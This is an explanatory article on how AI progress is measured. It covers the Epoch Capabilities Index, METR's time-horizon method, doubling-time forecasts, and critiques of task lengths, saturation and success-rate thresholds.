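The 1.9 is a ratio of two slopes, so the scale's arbitrary zero and unit don't affect it. But it measures an acceleration in progress only if a point gained in 2026 represents as much progress as a point gained in 2024. In the worked example, changing one slope from 1 to 0.5 doubled the strong model's lead. If a similar error made the recent gains look twice as large as they were, the true ratio would be 0.95, and progress would not have accelerated.

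Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But it warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

Steady growth in ECI points can correspond to accelerating growth in time horizons. When the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At a steady 14 points a year, a time horizon of 1 hour would grow to 7 hours after one year and 49 after two.

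The 1.9 ratio also depends on how the data are analyzed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

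In a rough check using Epoch AI's public data, Anthropic's best ECI rose from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 146.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or about 13 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 22 points a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. But no later Anthropic model in the data had beaten Fable 5 by September 1, and measuring to that date lowers the second rate to about 17 points a year, or 1.3 times the rate from February 2024 to September 2025.

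METR's data fill that gap by including models that Anthropic hadn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, without any change in the underlying rate, could explain the data from public models alone. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation much harder to defend.

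A jump could still account for part of the rise. According to Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organization 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain, and that allowing for this reduces the ratio to about 1.4. dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted the data well.

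The two readings give different forecasts. The recent AECI trend is about 29 points a year, so the earlier rate was about 15. If the acceleration continues at METR's estimate, the index will rise 29 points over the next year, while Ord's ratio implies a rise of about 21.

METR based its conclusion only partly on the index and found other internal evidence more informative. Anthropic redacted most of that evidence, so outsiders can't assess it properly. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

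The error could also go the other way. According to Rodriguez, METR notes that improvement in mathematics scores hasn't sped up much, even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

*Rosetta Stone* had already shown that an apparent acceleration can easily arise by chance. The paper simulated steady progress and applied a test designed to detect a doubling of its rate. The test raised a false alarm in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. The paper recommends using the test to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, not as proof.

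### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Models with similar index scores can differ widely on practical work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on the ECI, but Astra averaged 65% of the standard and Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher.

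None of the six models fully met the standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and have trouble identifying the most important findings. Avoiding these faults does little to raise a model's score on benchmarks with short, checkable answers.

These tasks come from one organization and were graded by its own staff, so the 17-point gap may not hold for other kinds of work. Still, the result is consistent with what Epoch AI acknowledged when it introduced the method, that benchmarks rarely capture real-world complexity. Epoch AI proposed adding benchmarks closer to real tasks. This would make the index more relevant to such work, but these tasks are slower to grade and fewer models would have scores on them.

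## How does the time horizon work, and why is it thought easier to extrapolate?

The time horizon measures an AI model's ability in hours of human work instead of as a percentage score. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, partly because benchmarks were saturating too quickly to track progress on any one of them for long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) explains how to calculate it.

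### From task times to a horizon

The method needs tasks of very different lengths, so Kwa and colleagues took 170 of them from three sets. The shortest are 66 single steps of software work that take between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take from 1 minute to 30 hours. One of these, which takes about 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data between two formats after working out the rules from examples. The last seven are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, each meant to take 8 hours. A program scores every task.

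People then attempt the tasks while being timed. METR's staff did the very short ones, and contractors with an average of about five years' experience did the rest, with bonuses for success and speed. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so if one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the length is 2 hours. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes the long tasks look shorter than they are, because fewer than half of the attempts on many of them succeeded.

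Next, each model attempts each task about eight times (METR now uses six), with software that lets it run commands and use tools. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Similar tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes, form a family. Each task's weight is divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of four counts as two tasks.

Finally, the researchers fit a curve to each model's results:

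P(success) = σ(β(log₂h − log₂t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the length doubles. As before, σ turns log-odds into a chance of success. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero, so the chance is 50%. The formula is the item curve again, with log₂h as the model's capability and log₂t as the item's difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by timing people on the tasks, whereas item response theory estimates it from the models' own results.

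Suppose a model has h = 2 hours and β = 0.6. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 1.2 and the chance is 77%. For an 8-hour task, two doublings longer than the horizon, the chance is 23%. The log-odds of an 80% chance are ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 2 hours halved 2.31 times, or about 24 minutes.

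So this model's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If β stays the same from one model to the next, both horizons must grow at the same rate. The measured rates were nearly equal, with the 50% horizon doubling every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204.

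A 2-hour horizon describes how hard a task the AI can do. It doesn't mean, as people often assume, that the AI can work on its own for 2 hours. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, mainly because they take fewer steps and often write the code in one go. An agent could finish a 2-hour task in 20 minutes, or work on it all day and fail. A series of short tasks also doesn't count as a long one. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

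The 2 hours is also the time a newcomer to the project would need. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so a 2-hour horizon may correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of work for someone who knows the code well.

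### The doubling time

Kwa and colleagues tested 12 models that were at the frontier when they were released, plus four that were close to it. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about 2 seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon in the first version of the paper, at about 50 minutes, and a later version adds o3, at 110 minutes. The frontier horizons lie close to a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, which indicates roughly exponential growth. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

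A rough calculation gives a similar rate. The time horizon rose from 2 seconds to 110 minutes in about 74 months, which is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings. That is one doubling every 6.3 months, a little faster than the fitted line because o3 lies above it.

METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January and raised the number that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the original suite to 131 on the revised one. The trend steepened because time-horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It didn't rerun the models from before 2023, but combining their old estimates with the new ones gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, the same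 as when all the models are measured on the original suite.

| Suite | Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Original | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Original | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Revised | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Revised | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The starting year matters more here than the choice of suite. Either progress sped up around 2024 or the shorter series, which contain few models, show faster growth by chance.

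METR published another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds far longer tasks than those in the original suite and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

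Extrapolating from a doubling time takes a few lines of arithmetic. A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.5 doublings above o3's 110 minutes. A model would reach a one-month horizon around the end of 2028 if the horizon doubles every 207 days, in August 2027 if it doubles every 131 days, and in March 2027 if it doubles every 109 days. The forecaster has to choose a doubling time, which can move the date by almost two years, but doesn't have to choose an S-curve or guess where it levels off.

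### How the time horizon handles uneven difficulty

How fast a benchmark score rises depends on how many items are at the difficulty level models have just reached. The time horizon separates this effect from the models' progress by including each task's length in the fit. The table below shows the same models on two invented suites of 100 tasks. One has 80 tasks of 15 minutes and 20 of 8 hours, and the other has 20 of 15 minutes and 80 of 8 hours. Every model has β = 0.6.

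| Time horizon | Score on the mostly short suite | Score on the mostly long suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 73% | 36% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 47% |
| 8 hours | 86% | 59% |
| 16 hours | 91% | 71% |

Progress seems to be slowing down on the mostly short suite, while the score on the mostly long one keeps rising by 11 or 12 points per step. Fitting METR's curve to either set of results gives the same four horizons, apart from sampling error, and the same steady doubling. The mix of task lengths still affects how precisely the suite measures each model, but it no longer changes the shape of the trend.

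Measuring difficulty outside the benchmark also helps with tasks that no model has solved, which item response theory can't rank. A task that takes a person 16 hours is three doublings above one that takes 2 hours, even if no model has solved it. Adding a hundred easy tasks to the suite would change the longer task's difficulty percentile but not the time a person needs to complete it.

The time horizon depends on the time a task takes humans being a good guide to how hard it is for AI. Kwa and colleagues averaged the models' success rates on each task and found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation. That relationship is strong, but the tasks range from 1 second to 30 hours, a factor of about 100,000. Among tasks of similar length, human time is a much weaker guide, as GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on tasks of about 2 hours showed.

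These errors matter less for the trend because the models largely share them. If a suite's 2-hour tasks are unusually easy, every model near that level will get too long a horizon. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon. If all the horizons were ten times too long, correcting them would lower the trend line by 3.3 doublings without changing its slope. At 207 days per doubling, that would delay every forecast milestone by a bit less than two years.

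An error that varies with task length does change the slope of the trend, though. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using its annotators' estimates of how long each fix would take. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, about half the 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the annotators underestimated the easiest problems by more than the hard ones, which would make the weaker models' horizons too short and the growth since then too fast. Human time is an independent measure of difficulty only if someone measures it instead of guessing.

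*BRIDGE* (2026) works in the other direction, using models' performance on tasks to predict how long those tasks take people. It forecasts that the 50% horizon will double about every six months, close to METR's original figure. This suggests that difficulty for models rises with human time over a wide range, though it can't show that this will hold for much longer tasks.

### How it handles saturation

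The time-horizon scale has no upper limit because a task can always be longer, whereas a percentage score cannot exceed 100. METR fits an exponential trend instead of an S-curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. An exponential also has no ceiling, so forecasters don't have to estimate one from early results, as they would for a percentage score, which must level off somewhere. Time horizons could keep rising, but not necessarily at the same rate.

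Measuring tasks by how long they take people also lets easy and hard tests share one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why this was difficult with older benchmarks. Someone watching speech recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted the scores for 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension scores would rise quickly after 2016. No single benchmark had questions easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR could compare the two models because it timed people on both one-second decisions and 8-hour projects.

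When models master the existing tasks, METR can add longer ones and still measure in hours of work, a unit that means the same thing in any task suite. The Epoch Capabilities Index can also add harder benchmarks, but its points have no meaning outside the index. Estimates of the time horizon can still change when the model doesn't. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes.

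The time-horizon scale has no upper limit, but a particular task suite can still run out of tasks that are hard enough. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't to bracket the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few to set an upper bound on its ability. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already describes the revised suite as nearly saturated. The time horizon can therefore extend measurement past saturation only as long as someone keeps producing and timing longer tasks.

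### Why would longer tasks be harder?

The link between length and difficulty has two simple explanations. A longer task has more steps at which something can go wrong and is more likely to contain one very hard step.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, develops the idea of many steps. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person, and that any failure ends the attempt. Its chance of success then falls exponentially with length, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

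P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon h is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of 2 hours has a 50% chance of completing a 2-hour task, a 25% chance of completing a 4-hour task and about a 6% chance of completing an 8-hour task.

Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, compares this with a model based on the hardest step. Each task draws a number of random values that stand for the difficulty of its subtasks, and a longer task draws more of them. The AI model draws random values too, and a more capable one draws more. It succeeds if its highest value beats the task's highest. With n draws for the AI model and m for the task, any of the n + m values is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success is n/(n + m). If the number of draws for a task is proportional to its length, this becomes:

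P(success) = h/(h + t)

The log-odds are ln h − ln t, which is METR's formula with β = ln 2, or about 0.69. So Hilton's argument predicts both the shape and the slope of the curve. The next table compares the two explanations with METR's curve at β = 0.6, for a horizon of 2 hours.

| Task length | Many steps (Ord) | Hardest step (Hilton) | METR's curve, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 89% | 86% |
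| 1 hour | 71% | 67% | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 33% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 11% | 14% |

Hilton ran METR's code to get the slopes for 14 models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The slopes range from 0.49 to 0.78 and average about 0.6, slightly below the predicted 0.69. Hilton expected a shortfall like this because random errors in the measured task lengths make the fitted curve flatter.

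Ord's model leaves out agents' ability to recover from small errors, and treats failure at any step as the end of the attempt. Hilton's leaves out the chance that an agent that can do the hardest step fails an easier one. Ord replied that it would be more natural to have the agent face steps of varying difficulty and multiply its chances of passing each one, but didn't know what curve this would produce.

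Ord later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the failure rate probably falls as the task goes on rather than staying constant. Hilton's formula has this property. Its failure rate per extra hour of task length is 1/(h + t), which is half as high for a task as long as the horizon as it is for a very short one. Ord's conclusion therefore supports Hilton's curve over a fixed half-life, though many other curves also have a falling failure rate.

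Either explanation gives some reason to extrapolate in doublings. An agent with a half-life of 2 hours has about a 0.58% chance of failing in each minute of human time. If developers halve that chance to 0.29%, the half-life doubles to 4 hours. Cutting the failure rate by the same proportion every year would make the horizon grow exponentially. In Hilton's model, doubling the number of draws does the same. But neither explanation shows why developers should achieve those improvements at a regular pace, so forecasters rely on the past trend for that.

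### The time horizon outside software

METR's tasks come almost entirely from software and research, so in July 2025 METR looked for similar trends in nine existing benchmarks. These cover science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming, computer use, video questions and self-driving. Some had measured human completion times, while others had only rough estimates. For the AIME mathematics contest, for example, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest.

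METR could estimate both h and β when it had results for individual items or for groups of easier and harder ones. Many benchmarks report only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both. For these, METR assumed β = 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and searched for the h at which the formula's average prediction over all the items equalled the actual score. For multiple-choice tests, it added a term for lucky guesses. When METR tried this shortcut on its own suite, the horizons were usually within 25% of those from the full method and always within a factor of two.

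The shortcut can be badly wrong when the true slope differs from the assumed one. Suppose that every item in a benchmark takes 30 minutes and that the best score rises from 20% to 90%. With β = 0.6, the horizon grows from 6 minutes to 6.3 hours, which is six doublings. If the true β is 1.2, it grows only from about 13 minutes to 1.8 hours, which is three doublings, so the shortcut makes progress look twice as fast as it is. METR saw this on LiveCodeBench, where success falls steeply with length and the shortcut overestimated both o4-mini's horizon and the growth in horizons. The errors are largest when the horizon is far from the length of a typical item, which happens when the score is close to 0% or 100%.

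The method fails when task length has little to do with difficulty. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half the models had a β below 0.25, which means doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. On Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on clips under 2 minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, the model would still get half the questions right on videos about 17 hours long. METR suspects that a question about a long video doesn't need many more steps than one about a short video. That would fit both explanations of why length matters, since there would be few extra steps to fail at and little added chance of a very hard one. Price is no better than video length as a substitute for working time. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, o1's success had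 no significant relationship with how much a job paid.

Converting scores into time horizons doesn't restore the information lost when a benchmark saturates. As GPQA Diamond saturated, the best models did hardly any worse on the questions that take people longest than on quicker ones, so METR couldn't measure their horizons reliably.

Among the benchmarks where the method worked, science questions, mathematics, programming and METR's own tasks all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, with doubling times of 2 to 6 months. Horizons for computer use, where models click and type in websites and programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. METR put this field around two years behind the others, which is consistent with a 50-fold gap, since that is 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at four months each. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software, which METR assessed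 by a different method, took about 20 months to double. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any of these fields.

The exponential pattern also appears outside METR's suite, but the doubling time ranges from 2 to 20 months, so a forecaster can't apply the doubling time for software to other kinds of work. The sample may also favour fast-moving fields, because people tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, and tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. Computer use was the only field METR found with very short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether fields that start far behind usually catch up or stall.

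## Where does the time horizon break down?

By early 2026, METR's task suite was nearly saturated, and its estimates for the best models had become very imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval, quoted by Lee, of 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, going from 5 to 66 hours would take about 16 months. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its published estimates and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks.

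### Too few long tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite take a person 8 hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. A rough calculation shows how little we can learn about a strong model from those 31 tasks. Suppose they all take exactly 8 hours, and the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles.

| True 50% horizon | Chance of success on an 8-hour task | Expected successes out of 31 |
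|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 40% | 12 |
| 12 hours | 59% | 18 |
| 24 hours | 72% | 22 |
| 66 hours | 86% | 27 |

A model with a 24-hour horizon would solve only about four more of the 31 longer tasks than a model with a 12-hour horizon. The standard error is nearly three tasks even if the 31 tasks are independent, and it is larger in practice because some belong to the same family. The shorter tasks do little to distinguish the two models, since both would pass most of them.

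Adding long tasks makes the estimate more precise. When METR raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper limit on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and had to estimate the length of the other 26. Opus 4.6 then left few of the longest tasks unsolved. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, it solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

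The original suite had a similar gap at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the suite's tasks were between 1 and 4 hours long, the range that frontier models' time horizons passed through in 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company that trained its models on similar problems could raise their time horizons, even unintentionally.

### The size of METR's own corrections

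In a March 2026 note, METR tested how much its estimates depend on choices in the analysis. Most of the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a mistaken penalty on steep curves | Down by up to 20% for recent models | Generally up |
| Using other curve shapes | Down by up to 35% for recent models | Up by up to 100% |
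| Using private tasks only | Down 40% for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others | Down for most recent models |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | Down 10–15% for recent models | Little change |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | Perhaps down 30% at the frontier (range 0–60%) | Perhaps up 20% (range 0–50%) |

METR has already removed the penalty from its published estimates, but the other changes are only tests.

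The shape of the curve matters because models sometimes fail trivial tasks. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on tasks far shorter than the horizon, and the fitting method heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. The penalty for a failure with a predicted chance of 0.1% is ten times the penalty for one with a predicted chance of 50%. The fitting method reduces this penalty by flattening the whole curve, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks and the 80% point towards shorter ones.

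A model's 50% time horizon can fall even when its results improve. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

METR also compared the curves by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting the model's results on it. The most accurate version gave every model the same slope. *How to game the METR plot* also argues that the horizon may add little information beyond plain accuracy. With a shared slope, two models with the same score, weighted by task family, must get the same horizon. The horizon therefore adds little when ranking models, but converting scores into hours still helps with trends because it corrects for an uneven mix of task lengths.

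Using only private tasks cuts Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did so well on five public tasks, the machine learning research problems from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one of these problems, while Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench problems. METR suspects that the drop simply reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

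Errors in the human times are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Errors this large tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone has overestimated its length.

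To estimate how errors in task length affect the horizons, METR added more random error to the lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. For Opus 4.6, this gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes on the full suite and 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks. METR warns against relying on these exact numbers, but the lower one is within the published interval and 1.2 doublings below the headline figure, or about five months of progress. The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so it would also flatten the latest part of the trend.

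### Who did the tasks, and what kind of tasks were they?

METR's corrections take the tasks and the people who did them as given. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that both are so flawed that the graph can't support conclusions about the speed of AI progress.

METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work. A program grades every result, the agent doesn't have to work with or compete against anyone, a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness". No model passed more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the main result.

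METR largely accepts the description. It says on its website that the tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the whole result than when a program checks it. This is difficult to fix, according to a January 2026 METR note by one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, because AI companies can train models on anything that a program can grade. To build gradable tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities, METR would need to make more realistic training environments than the companies do.

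Witkin's second objection is about the people who attempted the tasks. METR found its engineers mainly through its employees' professional contacts and paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Witkin argues that most people earned more by working slowly, because only the fastest person on a task got the bonus for speed. The 97 HCAST tasks in the original suite had 286 successful human attempts, or about three each. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

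METR didn't comment on Witkin's article before publication, but it conceded in its January note that top engineers would have been faster. Other choices probably made the recorded times too short. For example, METR ignored failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful times, when an ordinary average would have been about 25% longer.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* also describes errors in both directions. People hired to time tasks could drop those they were making no progress on and mostly had to stop after eight hours, so the times for hard tasks come from those who finished quickly and are too short. The estimate for the contributor's own task could instead be too long. Nobody hired to time it finished, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both were paid more if the reported time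 was longer.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with uncertain human times to measure how much such errors matter. The confidence intervals for the horizons grew by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Witkin is right that METR's intervals leave out errors in human timing, but random errors widen them only modestly.

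Witkin also estimates that about a third of the HCAST tasks in the original suite have public solutions and that nearly another third are public without solutions. METR's March count is lower for the newer suite, where 28 of 157 HCAST tasks have public statements and solutions. Excluding the public tasks made little difference to most models' 50% horizons, so leaked answers probably don't explain much of the trend.

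Witkin has a better argument about errors that grow with task length. A specialist might finish an engineer's 8-hour task in an hour but be no faster at a 10-second task. The longest tasks would then be much shorter than METR thinks, and the horizon would have grown more slowly. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, the effect would be the opposite, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether it did. According to the January note, Tom Cunningham of METR has warned that errors in the lengths of the long tasks could also distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

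In METR's small comparison, contractors took up to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If we make the deliberately harsh assumption that METR's longest times are 18 times too long and its shortest are exactly right, the rise from 2 seconds to 110 minutes between 2019 and 2025 shrinks from 11.7 doublings to 7.5, and each doubling takes about ten months instead of six. Growth would still be rapid and exponential, so Witkin's claim in Transformer that the graph shouldn't change anyone's views, except those of people who doubt that AI is improving at software, seems too strong.

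Trends over a year or two are much less reliable. In the discussion of *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, someone from METR described an early version of the graph that used only HCAST tasks and models released within six months of each other. Its forecast of the time horizon one year ahead ranged from 30 minutes to 2 years. METR added the one-second tasks largely to include much older models and estimate the slope more precisely.

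### Are equal doublings equal steps?

Forecasts that count doublings of the time horizon assume that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results, then fitted a flexible curve that converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. METR had recommended a similar curve for large benchmarks in its January note but hadn't used one itself, partly because it has too few tasks.

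Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. A model that can do 3-minute tasks is therefore close to doing 30-minute ones, whereas the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, requires a large improvement. So equal distances on METR's graph don't always represent equal gains in capability, which is a milder form of the y-axis problem.

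This doesn't account for the recent speed-up. In Lee's figures, the frontier horizon took 21 months to rise from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 40 minutes with o1, almost entirely across the easy stretch. It then rose 18-fold in 14 months, to 12 hours with Opus 4.6, across a harder stretch. The rise is still nearly eightfold using METR's lowest corrected figure for Opus 4.6, 5 hours 9 minutes, which comes from a slightly different curve. Progress therefore accelerated more on Fithian's scale than the doubling times suggest. But nobody can tell from these tasks whether the difficulty curve flattens again somewhere beyond 30 hours or gets steeper.

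### Why a 50% success rate?

When METR released its time-horizon estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, many commentators worried that the model had exceeded what METR's task suite could measure. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that this was true only at a 50% success rate, which is a low bar for work that has to be reliable. The suite still had room to measure longer horizons at 80%, and more room at 95%. Marcus also stressed that METR's graph covers only software, and that much of the recent gain may come from tools such as code interpreters rather than the models themselves.

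The time horizon on METR's curve depends heavily on the success rate chosen as the threshold. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 has much shorter horizons at higher success rates.

| Success rate | Time horizon | Delay at 131 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | None |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 10 months |
| 95% | 32 minutes | 21 months |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 33 months |

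If the trend's slope stays the same, requiring a higher success rate delays every milestone by the same amount of time. METR expects this to hold at success rates above 80% because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar. But no one has measured it, and models' failures on trivial tasks suggest that the curve is too optimistic at high success rates.

METR wrote in a January note that the current suite can't measure a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR also accepts that some jobs are worth handing to AI only if its success rate is above 98%, so Marcus's objection applies fully to those jobs.

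The 80% horizon depends partly on the shape of the fitted curve, which is determined by only two numbers, the 50% horizon and the slope. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first gave the model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. This suggests that Opus 4.5 was better at long tasks and no more reliable on short ones, but part of the result could come from the curve's shape.

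A new model's 80% horizon can be shorter than an older model's even if the new model does at least as well at every task length tested. Suppose the older model passes 77% of 30-minute tasks and 23% of 8-hour tasks, which gives it a 50% horizon of 2 hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. The new model also passes 77% of the 30-minute tasks but passes 50% of the 8-hour ones. Its 50% horizon is therefore 8 hours, but the curve through its results has half the slope. This flatter curve predicts a lower success rate on tasks under 30 minutes, which puts the 80% horizon at about 20 minutes.

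### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Evidence about long tasks also comes from outside benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed work for the company's own researchers without help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

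These rates are far below what METR's figures suggest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that METR's November update puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week. A model with a 40-hour horizon and the usual slope should pass about 91% of two-to-four-hour tasks.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, builds a broader criticism of AI forecasts around this gap. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes on Google's. Naam compares these with horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

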